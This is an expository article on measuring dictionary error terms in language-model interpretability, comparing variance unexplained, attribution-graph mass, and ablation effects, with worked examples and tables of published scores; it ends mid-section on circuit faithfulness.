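# Measuring how much of a model's computation its interpretability error terms carry: attribution mass against direct intervention

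## What error terms are and three ways to measure them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts turn inputs into outputs. For language models, much of this work relies on dictionaries, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite the dense vectors inside a model as sums of a few directions that a person can label. A dictionary never reproduces a vector exactly, and the part it misses is its error term. Researchers usually keep the error term as an unlabelled remainder, so that the dictionary's output plus the error equals the original vector. Some call this remainder "dark matter". It is hard to determine how much of a model's computation happens in it, partly because researchers measure different things: the length of the error vector, the share of traced influence that passes through it, or the change in the model's output when they alter it.

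### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a vector of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the earlier layers' contributions. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

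Attention layers move information between positions. An attention head first computes a pattern, a set of weights that determine how much each position draws on each earlier one. It then moves information according to those weights, through a fixed map. This second step is linear once the pattern is given, but the pattern itself depends nonlinearly on the residual stream.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the resulting numbers, which are the layer's neurons, and multiplies by a second matrix. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that these neurons are typically polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron performs many seemingly unrelated functions, so a reader learns little from a list of active neurons.

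Before each attention or MLP layer, the model also normalizes the residual stream, dividing the vector by a measure of its size. This measure depends on every component, so a change along one direction slightly rescales what the next layer receives along all the others.

### Dictionaries and what they leave over

Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to get around polysemantic neurons. An SAE takes an activation vector x from one place in the model, computes a long list of feature strengths that are nearly all zero, and adds up the matching directions:

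x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its learned direction and b is a constant vector. Training pushes down the squared distance between x and x̂, and in most designs it also penalizes feature activity, which keeps the list of active features short. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the company Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features. On average fewer than 300 of them were active on a given token. The error term e is what remains after the subtraction:

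x = x̂ + e, or activation = reconstruction + error.

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it imitates an MLP layer's computation instead of reconstructing an activation. It takes the layer's input and predicts the layer's output y. Its error is e = y − ŷ, where ŷ is the prediction. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

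Some of the error comes from imperfect fitting. A penalty on feature strength makes the dictionary underestimate the strength of features it has correctly found, and many features in a large dictionary never switch on (roughly 65% of them in the 34-million-feature SAE). Some of the error probably comes from concepts too rare for the dictionary to have learned, or from structure in the model that isn't sparse.

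In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map from the activation x to the error vector and found that it predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance, depending on the SAE. The error's squared length was more predictable, at 70% to 95%. Larger SAEs mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones. The paper summarizes the result for the vector as "about half", which is a little loose. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the statistic averages a score over coordinates with unequal variances, so it need not equal the share of total error variance. Either way, the error has a good deal of structure, which a later layer could use.

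### Why the local replacement model is exact

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLP layers with a trained cross-layer transcoder to build what they call a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model and their largest transcoder, with 10 million features, the replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for about 50% of test prompts. They kept only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so that trivial continuations would not inflate the figure. Without correction, an error at one layer changes the input to the next, and the discrepancies compound.

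Half is too low for a stand-in meant to explain the original, so they build a second object, the local replacement model, separately for each prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes the construction. The method starts by running the original model on the prompt. At every layer and position, it subtracts the transcoder's output from the true MLP output and adds the difference back in as a constant. It then freezes the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values from that run. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's activation function. The input to that function, the feature's pre-activation, is a sum of contributions from tokens, earlier features and error terms.

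This model reproduces the original's output exactly, but that doesn't show that it computes the output in the same way. At each layer the corrected output is ŷ + (y − ŷ), which equals y for any ŷ. If a transcoder output zero on every input, its error terms would be the entire MLP outputs, and the local replacement model built from it would still match the original while explaining nothing about any MLP layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. To learn whether the two models work alike, one has to perturb both and compare the results. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the same construction to the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], fixing one prompt and one denoising step, and the outputs again match up to floating-point error.

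An attribution graph, built from the local replacement model, has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. Each edge gives the direct linear contribution of one node to another. For an edge from an error node to a feature, this is the dot product of the error vector, carried forward through the frozen linear maps, with the direction to which the feature responds. No edges lead into an error node, because the construction treats the error as a constant. Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". The error does have causes in the real model and would differ on another prompt, but the graph doesn't show those causes.

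Sometimes this ruins the analysis. The same researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the inputs to the refusal features.

### Three measures

The simplest measure is the size of the error vector. One can report its length, ‖e‖, but a length means little without a scale, so most papers report the fraction of variance unexplained:

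FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation and E is an average over tokens. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 200 from their mean, and reconstructions miss by an average of 30, the FVU is 0.15, and the dictionary "explains 85% of the variance". A dictionary that always guessed the mean would score 1, and a bad one can score worse than that.

FVU takes little compute and needs no further runs of the model, but it weights every direction by its variance, and the directions with the most variance are not necessarily the ones the model uses most. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes a severe case, in which a few abnormally large values put most of the variance in the middle layers of many models along a single direction. If that direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost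 perfectly, the FVU outside it is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported FVU, or 100 times at w = 0.99. The paper's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

Shi and colleagues collect evidence that a component's variance can understate or overstate its effect on a model's output. In one experiment, one component of the vectors that represent concepts inside a model accounted for a median of 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's component put that other concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the much larger remainder. In another experiment, replacing the value of the highest-variance direction at one site with values from other inputs had no effect after the first token position, although a dictionary had used 593 features to represent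 that direction.

Attribution mass is the share of the graph's total path weight to the output that starts at error nodes. If paths from tokens carry a weight of 6 and paths from error nodes carry 4, the errors' attribution mass is 40%. The usual summaries are the replacement score, which is the token-to-output share that avoids error nodes, and the completeness score, which gives partial credit node by node. Unlike FVU, attribution mass depends on an error vector's direction, because an error that no later feature or output responds to gets no weight. However, it describes the local replacement model, including its frozen parts. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025), the paper on a widely used open-source tool for drawing these graphs, treats a high value as a warning that the graph may be missing important mechanisms.

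The third measure, causal effect, is how much the output changes when researchers intervene on the error term in a running model by removing it, resampling it or holding it fixed. There are several ways to score this change, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose only two next tokens are possible, and the intervention lowers the probability the model gives the correct one from 0.8 to 0.5.

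- KL divergence compares the whole distributions: 0.8·ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19 nats.
- Added loss, or added cross-entropy, looks only at the correct token: ln(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47 nats.
- The logit difference between the two tokens falls from ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 to 0, a change of 1.39.

These measures can disagree. An intervention that makes the correct token more likely has a negative added loss and a positive KL divergence. One that lowers both logits equally, in favour of a third token, leaves the logit difference unchanged. Added loss is common in work on SAEs, where the usual experiment replaces x with x̂, which deletes the error at one site. Delisle and Tan call the resulting rise in cross-entropy the splice cost.

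*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that the measures can disagree. The paper replaced MLP layers in the open model Gemma 3 4B with a crude alternative to a transcoder, which keeps the most active neurons (around 50) and drops the rest. Alone, this gave high KL divergence and an FVU above 1. After a single linear map was trained to correct the pruned output, KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, but FVU stayed substantially higher than theirs. Extra correction terms lowered FVU further but did not improve KL divergence. The neurons had a worse replacement score than one family of transcoders at practical levels of sparsity, but not worse than another.

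Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. That seems plausible, but their linear map was trained partly on KL divergence, whereas transcoders are ordinarily trained only on reconstruction and sparsity. This gave the neurons some advantage on the test where they did better. Still, ranking the two methods by FVU alone would have given the wrong order for predicting outputs.

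### Published figures with different denominators

Papers often report a single number for how much of a model remains unexplained. Shi and colleagues compare four of the best-known numbers.

| Source | Model | What the figure counts | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | activation variance | at least 65% explained |
| Engels and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | activation variance | unexplained share fitted as 0.186 + 2.708·n^(−0.317), for n features |
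| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | weighted paths in attribution graphs | replacement score 0.61, so 39% through error nodes (0.37 and 63% with per-layer transcoders) |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | prompts whose graph gave satisfying insight | about a quarter |

The formula in the second row gives about 31% unexplained at 16,000 features and 22% at a million. It levels off at 18.6%, though this limit is extrapolated beyond the largest SAE in the study.

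Restated as unexplained shares, the rows come to at most 35%, at least 19%, 39% and roughly 75%. According to the survey, these shares have different denominators and nobody can convert one into another. The first two divide by the variance of activations at a single layer. The third divides by path weight in a graph with frozen attention. The last divides by the number of prompts the researchers tried, and it depends on their own judgment of what counts as satisfying, which they call hard to quantify. A prompt can count as unexplained in that last figure even if the error terms played no part, because the interesting step happened in attention or the graph was too tangled to follow.

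The spread appears even within a single model. For one 10-million-feature transcoder on an 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, 39% of path weight through error nodes, and a different top token on about half of the test prompts when the errors are left out. These figures differ because each measures something different about the same error vectors.

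### Presence claims and absence claims

How much large error terms matter depends on what someone wants to conclude. They do little harm to a presence claim, which is a claim that a model performs a certain computation. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and in the graph the model appeared to reach "Austin" through an internal step for Texas. They checked this in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and swapping the Texas features for California ones made the model answer "Sacramento". The error terms may hide much other machinery, and Lindsey and colleagues think a memorized shortcut operates alongside the two-step route, but the intervention on the Texas features worked regardless. They describe their case studies as existence proofs, which seems right.

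An absence claim holds that a model does not perform some computation on a stated set of inputs. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Haiku, when it writes a rhyming couplet, often picks the rhyme word before it starts the second line. Features for the planned word appeared in about half of the poems examined. The paper does not make the absence claim that Haiku wrote the other half without a plan, because the transcoder may lack features for those words, in which case the plan would be in the error terms.

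Inferring "there is no such plan" from "we found no such features" requires an upper limit on what the error terms could be doing, and the inference is only as good as the measure that supplies that limit. FVU is a poor choice because it can hide failures on rare tokens. If a dictionary fails completely on one token in 10,000, and those tokens have ordinary variance, FVU rises by 0.0001, which is too little to notice, even if the computation in question happens on exactly those tokens. Averaging KL divergence over ordinary text has a similar weakness, because an effect confined to rare inputs nearly vanishes in the mean. The choice of measure matters more for absence claims, where the number is most of the evidence, than for presence claims, which rest on the features found and the interventions run.

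## The case for reading attribution mass from the graph

FVU is an average over a corpus, so it doesn't show whether the errors matter on a particular prompt. Attribution mass is computed from a graph of that prompt, without disturbing the model. A cruder test is to run the replacement model without its error terms. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "hard" evaluation because one bad error can ruin the final output, and because later layers receive inputs unlike those the transcoders were trained on. With the graph, researchers instead trace each error forward from the model's actual activations.

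The graph also gives a separate value for each node, which helps with prompts like the scrambled malware request, where error nodes hid the inputs to the refusal features. Ameisen and colleagues are not surprised by this, because the text is far from typical prompts and the transcoder probably predicts the model's activity badly on it. The graph shows the problem at particular positions and in the inputs of particular features, which an average over ordinary text would not reveal.

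Attribution mass is also useful for comparing dictionaries. A transcoder that covers a whole model has a separate FVU at each layer, and researchers usually average them. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained cross-layer transcoders on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base. When every layer had the same feature budget, FVU was about 5 to 12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. A plain average doesn't account for how much the output depended on each of those layers. Attribution mass weights each layer's errors by their influence on the output, and it always divides by the total path weight into that output, whichever dictionary supplied the features.

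The remaining argument is that attribution takes less compute than intervention. One backward pass from a target node gives the direct contribution of every earlier node to it, whereas Hanna and colleagues point out that ablating n features one by one takes on the order of n forward passes. Their tool handles models of up to 14 billion parameters and can trace the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on a free cloud GPU. For error nodes, though, the saving is doubtful. A full graph needs a backward pass for every feature it traces, and there is only one error node per layer and position. The main transcoder of Zhuo and colleagues has 360 active features and 36 error nodes per token, so removing every error node in turn would take fewer passes than drawing the full graph. Attribution mass takes little extra compute because researchers have usually drawn the graph already, to look for a circuit.

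### From edge weights to path weights

The weight of an edge from a feature is the feature's activation multiplied by a virtual weight. To get the virtual weight, one takes the vector that the source feature writes, carries it forward through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, and takes its dot product with the direction to which the target responds. A cross-layer feature writes at several layers, so one adds up the results for every layer before the target. An error node has no separate activation, and the error vector itself takes the place of the written vector:

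feature s to target t: weight = aₛ · wₛₜ

error e to target t: weight = eᵀ J vₜ

Here aₛ is the source's activation, wₛₜ is the virtual weight, J is the frozen linear map between the two places in the model, and vₜ is the target's input direction.

Suppose a small graph has one token, one feature, two error nodes and one output. The feature receives +3 from the token and +1 from the earlier error node, so its pre-activation is 4. If this exceeds the feature's threshold, its activation is 4, and with a virtual weight of 1.5 it contributes +6 to the output. The output also receives −2 from the later error node and +2 directly from the token.

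Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide each by the total entering its target, so that the inputs to every node sum to one. The output's inputs have absolute values of 6, 2 and 2, which become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The feature's inputs become 0.75 and 0.25. Call the matrix of these normalized weights A, with targets as rows and sources as columns. Its square, A², holds the total weight of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, A³ holds the three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix adds them all up:

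B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends by itself, because the graph has no loops. In the small graph the longest path has two steps, and four paths lead to the output from a node with no inputs of its own:

| Path | Weight |
|---|---|
| token → output | 0.20 |
| token → feature → output | 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 |
| earlier error → feature → output | 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 |
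| later error → output | 0.20 |

The weights sum to 1. The two error paths carry 0.35, which is the attribution mass, and the remaining 0.65 is the replacement score. Both figures are also probabilities for a random walk that starts at the output and steps backwards, choosing each input with a probability equal to its normalized weight. The attribution mass is the chance that the walk ends at an error node.

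Papers often describe the replacement score as the share of paths from tokens that avoid error nodes. That wording is slightly misleading, because error nodes have no incoming edges, so every path from a token avoids them.

The completeness score looks at each node's direct inputs. Zhuo and colleagues define it as the non-error share of a node's inputs, averaged over the nodes that have inputs and weighted by each node's influence on the output, with the output itself at weight one. In the small graph the output's share is 0.8, at weight 1, and the feature's share is 0.75, at weight 0.6:

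completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.6) = 0.78

The result depends on the details of the definition. If the average also included the token and the errors, each counted as fully explained because no error feeds it, the same graph would score 0.87. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values, which would cut the attribution mass from 0.35 to 0.19. Researchers also differ on which outputs to include. Hanna and colleagues' tool traces back from up to ten likely next tokens, and Ameisen and colleagues weight each output by its probability, whereas Zhuo and colleagues use only the most likely token.

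### Published scores

For their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report replacement scores of 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders, and completeness scores of 0.80 and 0.78. These scores come from a table of links to example graphs. Both graphs are for the same prompt, so the scores are not averages over the 260 prompts in the evaluation set. Judging by the label, the prompt is "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". Ameisen and colleagues call these graphs representative and report the averages separately. In the averages, too, moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders brought the largest methodological gain, and adding features brought large but diminishing gains.

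The linked graphs are also pruned, and it is unclear whether the scores describe them before or after pruning. This can make a large difference, because the scores of a pruned graph count as error any features that the transcoder found but pruning removed. On another prompt, which asks for an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with light pruning (236 nodes left), 0.70 with the default setting (55 nodes) and 0.58 with the harshest (27 nodes). Comparisons between dictionaries should therefore use unpruned graphs.

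Most scores published since then do come with averages or at least typical values. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint report by several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues used the replacement score to compare transcoder designs on GPT-2 over 260 prompts. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a paper on an open-source training library, gives approximate scores for two small models as a check that the library reproduces earlier work. Zhuo and colleagues used the same 100 prompts to score four cross-layer transcoders that differ in how they choose which features are active.

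| Source | Model | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, cross-layer | 18-layer research model, apparently one prompt | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, per-layer | same model and prompt | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, one per-layer design | GPT-2 | 0.723 | not given |
| *CLT-Forge*, cross-layer | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
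| Zhuo and colleagues, cross-layer | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.577 to 0.617 | 0.889 to 0.902 |

Comparing rows from different papers is risky because the prompts, the models and the handling of awkward tokens all differ. GPT-2's first token, for instance, has an abnormally large activation, so Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues put an extra token in front of each prompt and left it out of the attribution. Comparisons within a paper are more useful and sometimes reveal things that reconstruction error misses. In the same report, adding a linear shortcut to per-layer transcoders lowered reconstruction error on GPT-2 but did not raise replacement scores. The report attributes this to the shortcut passing along errors from earlier layers. Reconstruction error counts everything that comes through the shortcut in the dictionary's favor, while the replacement score counts only the part that started in features.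 The second convention is better for tracing a computation.

Other disagreements are harder to interpret. In the experiments of Zhuo and colleagues, the transcoder with the worst FVU (32%, against 27 to 29% for the rest) had the second-best replacement score. They attribute this to its larger number of active features, 452 per token against 360 or fewer, which gives influence more feature paths to follow. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, found something similar on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared ordinary SAEs trained on single tokens, SAEs trained on the average activation over a conversational turn, and a nested design that learns both kinds of feature. Over 300 conversations, the nested design scored best on both measures, although it reconstructed single tokens slightly worse than the ordinary SAE (a normalized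 error of 0.167 against 0.162).

### Path length and the replacement score

The two graphs of Ameisen and colleagues have almost equal completeness, at 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores are 0.61 and 0.37. Much of the gap probably comes from path length. If a fraction c of each node's input comes from non-error nodes, a backward walk of k steps avoids errors with a probability of about cᵏ. For a different prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report average path lengths of 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. With these lengths, the formula gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40. The close match is partly luck, since the lengths and the scores come from different prompts, but it suggests that shorter paths can raise a graph's replacement score a lot with hardly any reduction in the errors at each step.

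Shorter paths are easier to read and have fewer places where one missing feature can break the chain, but they can also misrepresent the model. On an analogy prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks about Copenhagen, the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at the first layer. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across layers, which the cross-layer graph could not show. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the real model does this too, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful to it. The graph with the lower attribution mass would then be the less accurate one.

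### Testing influence by ablating features

Attribution mass is useful only if influence in the graph predicts the effect of changing the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on 20 prompts. They ablated each feature in turn, trying several ranges of layers, and measured the KL divergence between the model's output with and without the ablation. They then correlated the log of that divergence with the logs of three predictors. The feature's influence over all paths predicted the effect best, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation alone.

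They also tested influence between pairs of features. For each pair, they compared the earlier feature's influence on the later one with the relative change in the later feature's activation when they ablated the earlier one. The average rank correlation was 0.72. In the three examples they plot, few pairs had high influence but no effect, or low influence but a large effect.

This is decent evidence that influence ranks features sensibly. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the agreement comes from the design of the experiment. With attention patterns fixed, ablating a feature is almost bound to confirm its direct edges, because the intervention and the graph use the same linear map. The informative agreement is on indirect effects, where one feature acts on another through a third.

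Ranking nodes correctly is also much easier than estimating their shares of the effect. If the effect grew as the square of the influence, the logarithms of the two would still correlate perfectly, so the validation would look just as good. But a node with twice the influence would have four times the effect, and error nodes with 39% of the influence could have far more or far less than 39% of the effect.

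The more serious gap is that these experiments ablated only features, not error nodes. A reasonable argument for extending the result to error nodes is that the graph carries both kinds of vector forward through the same frozen map, which doesn't depend on where a vector came from. But training selects features to be few and separately useful, whereas an error vector is whatever was left over and may mix small contributions from many sources. Attribution mass also adds up error nodes across every layer and position, while the experiments removed one feature at a time. The results from these 20 prompts leave open whether influence works equally well for the sum of several hundred error vectors.

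Later work has tested edges on more inputs, but again by changing features. Der and colleagues made 36,000 interventions, testing the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph for 300 conversations and three kinds of SAE. In each intervention, they added a small vector along the source feature's direction and recorded the change in the target. The sign of the change matched the edge nearly 100% of the time on average, and at least 95% in every graph. The correlation between edge weight and effect weakened as conversations grew longer. They expected this, because an edge is a first-order approximation and higher-order effects can matter more in longer inputs. Replacement and completeness scores rose over the same conversations, so the graphs appeared more complete on longer inputs even though their edges were less accurate. The researchers suggested possible reasons for the rise, such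 as computation spreading across more feature nodes, but did not test them.

The most direct comparison between error mass and the effect of removing errors comes from an attempt to improve a dictionary. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues further trained per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 to reduce the KL divergence between the original model and the replacement model, with every error term left out. They expected the error nodes to become less important in the graphs. The divergence fell by about 40%, from 0.33 to 0.20, while the fraction of variance unexplained barely changed, from 0.226 to 0.23. But the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705, so the errors' attribution mass rose from 27.7% to 29.5%, even though leaving them out did less damage. This was one experiment on one small model, and a different balance between the training objectives might have changed the result. Still, it is a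 good reason not to infer the damage from attribution mass.

### Errors that cancel

One objection to using absolute values is that errors with opposite signs can cancel. If an output receives +4 from a feature, +3 from one error and −3 from another, the absolute values sum to 10 and the errors account for 6, so the attribution mass is 0.6. But removing both errors leaves the output's total input unchanged at 4. Setting negative edges to zero lowers the attribution mass only to 3/7, or 0.43. The earlier small graph has a milder version of this problem: its attribution mass is 0.35, but removing both errors moves the output only from 6 to 6.5, provided the feature stays active.

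Defenders of the measure can reasonably reply that a signed sum would give the errors a mass of zero even though two strong influences had gone untraced. Removing either error alone would move the output by 3. Opposing influences are also normal in these models. When the 18-layer model names Michael Jordan's sport, features related to basketball raise the score for "basketball" and lower the score for "football". A measure of how much of the computation the graph leaves out should count both effects.

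The reply works if the two errors come from two real mechanisms, but they may not. Suppose the MLP at layer 6 writes a vector that the transcoder wrongly assigns to layer 5. The layer-5 error is minus the vector, and the layer-6 error is plus the vector. If only the output reads the vector, the features capture the right contribution but place it one layer too early, and the graph still shows two large errors. Attribution mass can't distinguish this harmless case from one where two mechanisms are missing.

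Absolute values can also make errors look too small. If two features contribute +18 and −18 and an error contributes +4, the error's attribution mass is 4/40, or 0.1, but removing it takes away the output's entire net input. Extra active features can dilute the errors in this way even when the features mostly cancel each other, which is one possible explanation for the high replacement score that Zhuo and colleagues found for their transcoder with the worst FVU. Thresholds can also make attribution mass understate an error's effect. In the small graph, the earlier error supplies 1 of the feature's 4 units of input and has a mass of 0.15. If the feature's threshold were 3.5, removing that error would switch the feature off and eliminate its whole contribution of +6. These cases are worse for an absence claim than the cancelling errors are, because someone would cite a low attribution mass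 as evidence that little is missing.

### What the scores are for

Ameisen and colleagues use these scores to track improvements in dictionary training and to flag prompts that the method handles poorly, not as fundamental quantities to optimize. Both uses hold up against most of the objections above. Flagging doesn't require much precision, because a researcher who sees error nodes dominate a graph knows to distrust it, whether their true share is 70% or 90%. Comparing similar dictionaries on the same prompts is also fairly safe, though less so when their designs differ in path length or in the number of active features.

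They also distinguish the scores from faithfulness, which is whether the model really uses the mechanisms in the graph. They note that even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data might have learned a different function from the model's and fail on unfamiliar inputs. Its graphs on the training data would still have an attribution mass of zero. They don't score the simplified diagrams in their case studies either, since these deliberately omit parts that are necessary but uninteresting.

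Later papers make the claim more strongly. Zhuo and colleagues write that the fraction of influence routed through features measures how much of the computation the graph explains, and Der and colleagues describe the scores similarly. This goes beyond the available evidence, which shows that influence ranks single features well but gives little indication of how much of the computation a given percentage of path weight represents. Neither paper proposes a score above which the remaining errors would be negligible.

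## The case for changing error terms and measuring the output

In an attribution graph, an error term acts only through the frozen linear maps. In the real model, it can also change which earlier tokens an attention head attends to, or rescale everything the next layer receives. Researchers who change the error term and run the rest of the model don't have to estimate these effects one by one, because the new output reflects all of them, including any that nobody has thought of. They can also measure the combined effect in the model's output, for example as KL divergence in nats or as a change in the logit difference between two answers.

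Changing error terms and measuring the output avoids two problems with attribution mass. When errors cancel, a researcher can remove one or both and report each result, without choosing a rule for negative edges. And if removing an error pushes a feature below its threshold, the measured effect includes the loss of everything the feature contributed.

Researchers also already treat interventions as the deciding test. Ameisen and colleagues treat the mechanisms in their graphs as hypotheses that perturbation experiments must confirm, and they tested their influence scores against ablations. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a six-level scale, and claims near the top require an intervention and a measured change in behavior. It would be odd to trust an estimate over an ablation when the two disagree about what an error term does.

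### What to put in the error's place

An intervention needs a new value for the error term, and the choice of value changes the question. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the effect of changing any node in a model as a difference between two runs. For an error term e it is

effect = m(x | do(e = e′)) − m(x)

Here m is a number that summarizes the model's output on prompt x, and do(e = e′) means that the researchers set the error e to a new value e′ and let all the later layers recompute.

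Take a model that has to choose between "have" and "has", and let m be the logit of the plural verb minus that of the singular one. Suppose that the error at one site adds 3 to m when the subject is plural and 1 when it is singular, that half of the prompts are of each kind, and that effects simply add up. On a plural prompt, the four usual interventions give different answers:

| Intervention | New value of the error | Change in m | Question it answers |
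|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping (zero ablation) | zero | −3 | How well does the model do with the dictionary's reconstruction alone? |
| Averaging (mean ablation) | average over the task's prompts | −1 | How much does the output depend on this error's difference from a typical one? |
| Resampling | value from a random prompt of the task | 0 or −2, so −1 on average | What happens if the error is a real one but carries no information about this prompt? |
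| Patching | value from the paired singular prompt | −2 | How much of the difference between these two prompts passes through the error? |

Of the 3 units in this example, 2 are common to every prompt in the task and 1 depends on the subject's number. Dropping the error term removes both parts. Averaging removes only the part that depends on the subject, and patching reverses that part, which doubles its measured effect. All four figures are correct, so a paper that reports "the effect of the error term" is incomplete unless it names the replacement value.

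Averaging and resampling agree here because the effects are additive. They may disagree in a real model, because later layers respond nonlinearly and the average of many error vectors may not resemble any of them. Dropping and averaging give nearly the same result on ordinary text, because training on squared error leaves the average error close to zero (the dictionary's constant vector b can absorb any average that remains). The average error can be large on a narrow set of similar sentences, so the two interventions can give different results.

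Patching is the most targeted of the four, but it can't detect anything that the two prompts share. An error with the same value on both prompts has a patching effect of exactly zero, even if the model would fail without it. This may be why *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that averaging gives much more complete circuits than patching does. The paper also repeats three objections to averaging from earlier work: it can give the model unfamiliar inputs, its effects on performance are hard to predict, and it removes variation that the model may need. Causal scrubbing is stricter. It swaps in real activations from other inputs that should be interchangeable if the proposed explanation is right. The paper's circuits looked adequate under averaging but did not fully pass causal scrubbing, and in early experiments even one of its two conditions was much harder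 to meet than the test with averages.

### Dropping one error at a time

The easiest experiment is to drop the error of one SAE and record the added loss on ordinary text. An earlier version of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), reports this added loss for every layer of Pythia-70M, an open model with six layers and 70 million parameters. They trained a separate SAE on each attention layer's output, each MLP layer's output and the residual stream after each layer.

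| Site of the SAE | Variance left unexplained | Added loss when the error is dropped (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 8 to 17% | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| MLP outputs | 1 to 15% | 0.06 to 0.15 |
| Residual stream | 4 to 15% | 0.24 to 0.58 |

The three kinds of SAE leave similar shares of variance unexplained, but the loss added by dropping their error terms differs by a factor of ten or more between attention outputs and the residual stream. The mismatch is larger for some individual pairs. Dropping the error of the layer 4 attention SAE, which misses 17% of the variance, adds 0.01 nats, while dropping the error of the layer 3 residual-stream SAE, which misses only 4%, adds 0.58. A researcher who used unexplained variance to decide which of these two misses more computation would choose the wrong one.

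The difference probably comes from what each vector contains. An attention or MLP output is one layer's addition to the residual stream, so when the dictionary misses part of it, the rest of the stream still reaches the next layer intact. The residual stream at a given depth is everything the later layers receive at that position, so if the SAE misses something there and the researcher drops the error, nothing else at that position carries it forward.

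Marks and colleagues also express the added loss as a percentage. They divide it by the loss from setting the whole activation to zero, and count the remainder as recovered. Both SAEs recover 95% by this measure. But zeroing the whole residual stream at layer 3 adds about 12 nats of loss, while zeroing the attention output at layer 4 adds perhaps 0.2, so the missing 5% is a much larger loss for the residual stream. The percentage hides this difference, so the size of the effect on behavior is visible only in the undivided loss.

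### Faithfulness and its denominator

Much of the work on circuits does divide. To find out how much of a behavior a set of nodes C can produce without help, Marks and colleagues set every other node to its average value and compute

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) is the score of the full model, m(C) is the score with only C left intact, and m(∅) is the score with every node averaged. They call F the faithfulness of C. If the full model prefers the correct verb by 5 logits, the fully averaged model by 0 and the circuit by 4, then F = 0.8. To measure the errors, one leaves all of them out of C and looks at how far F falls.

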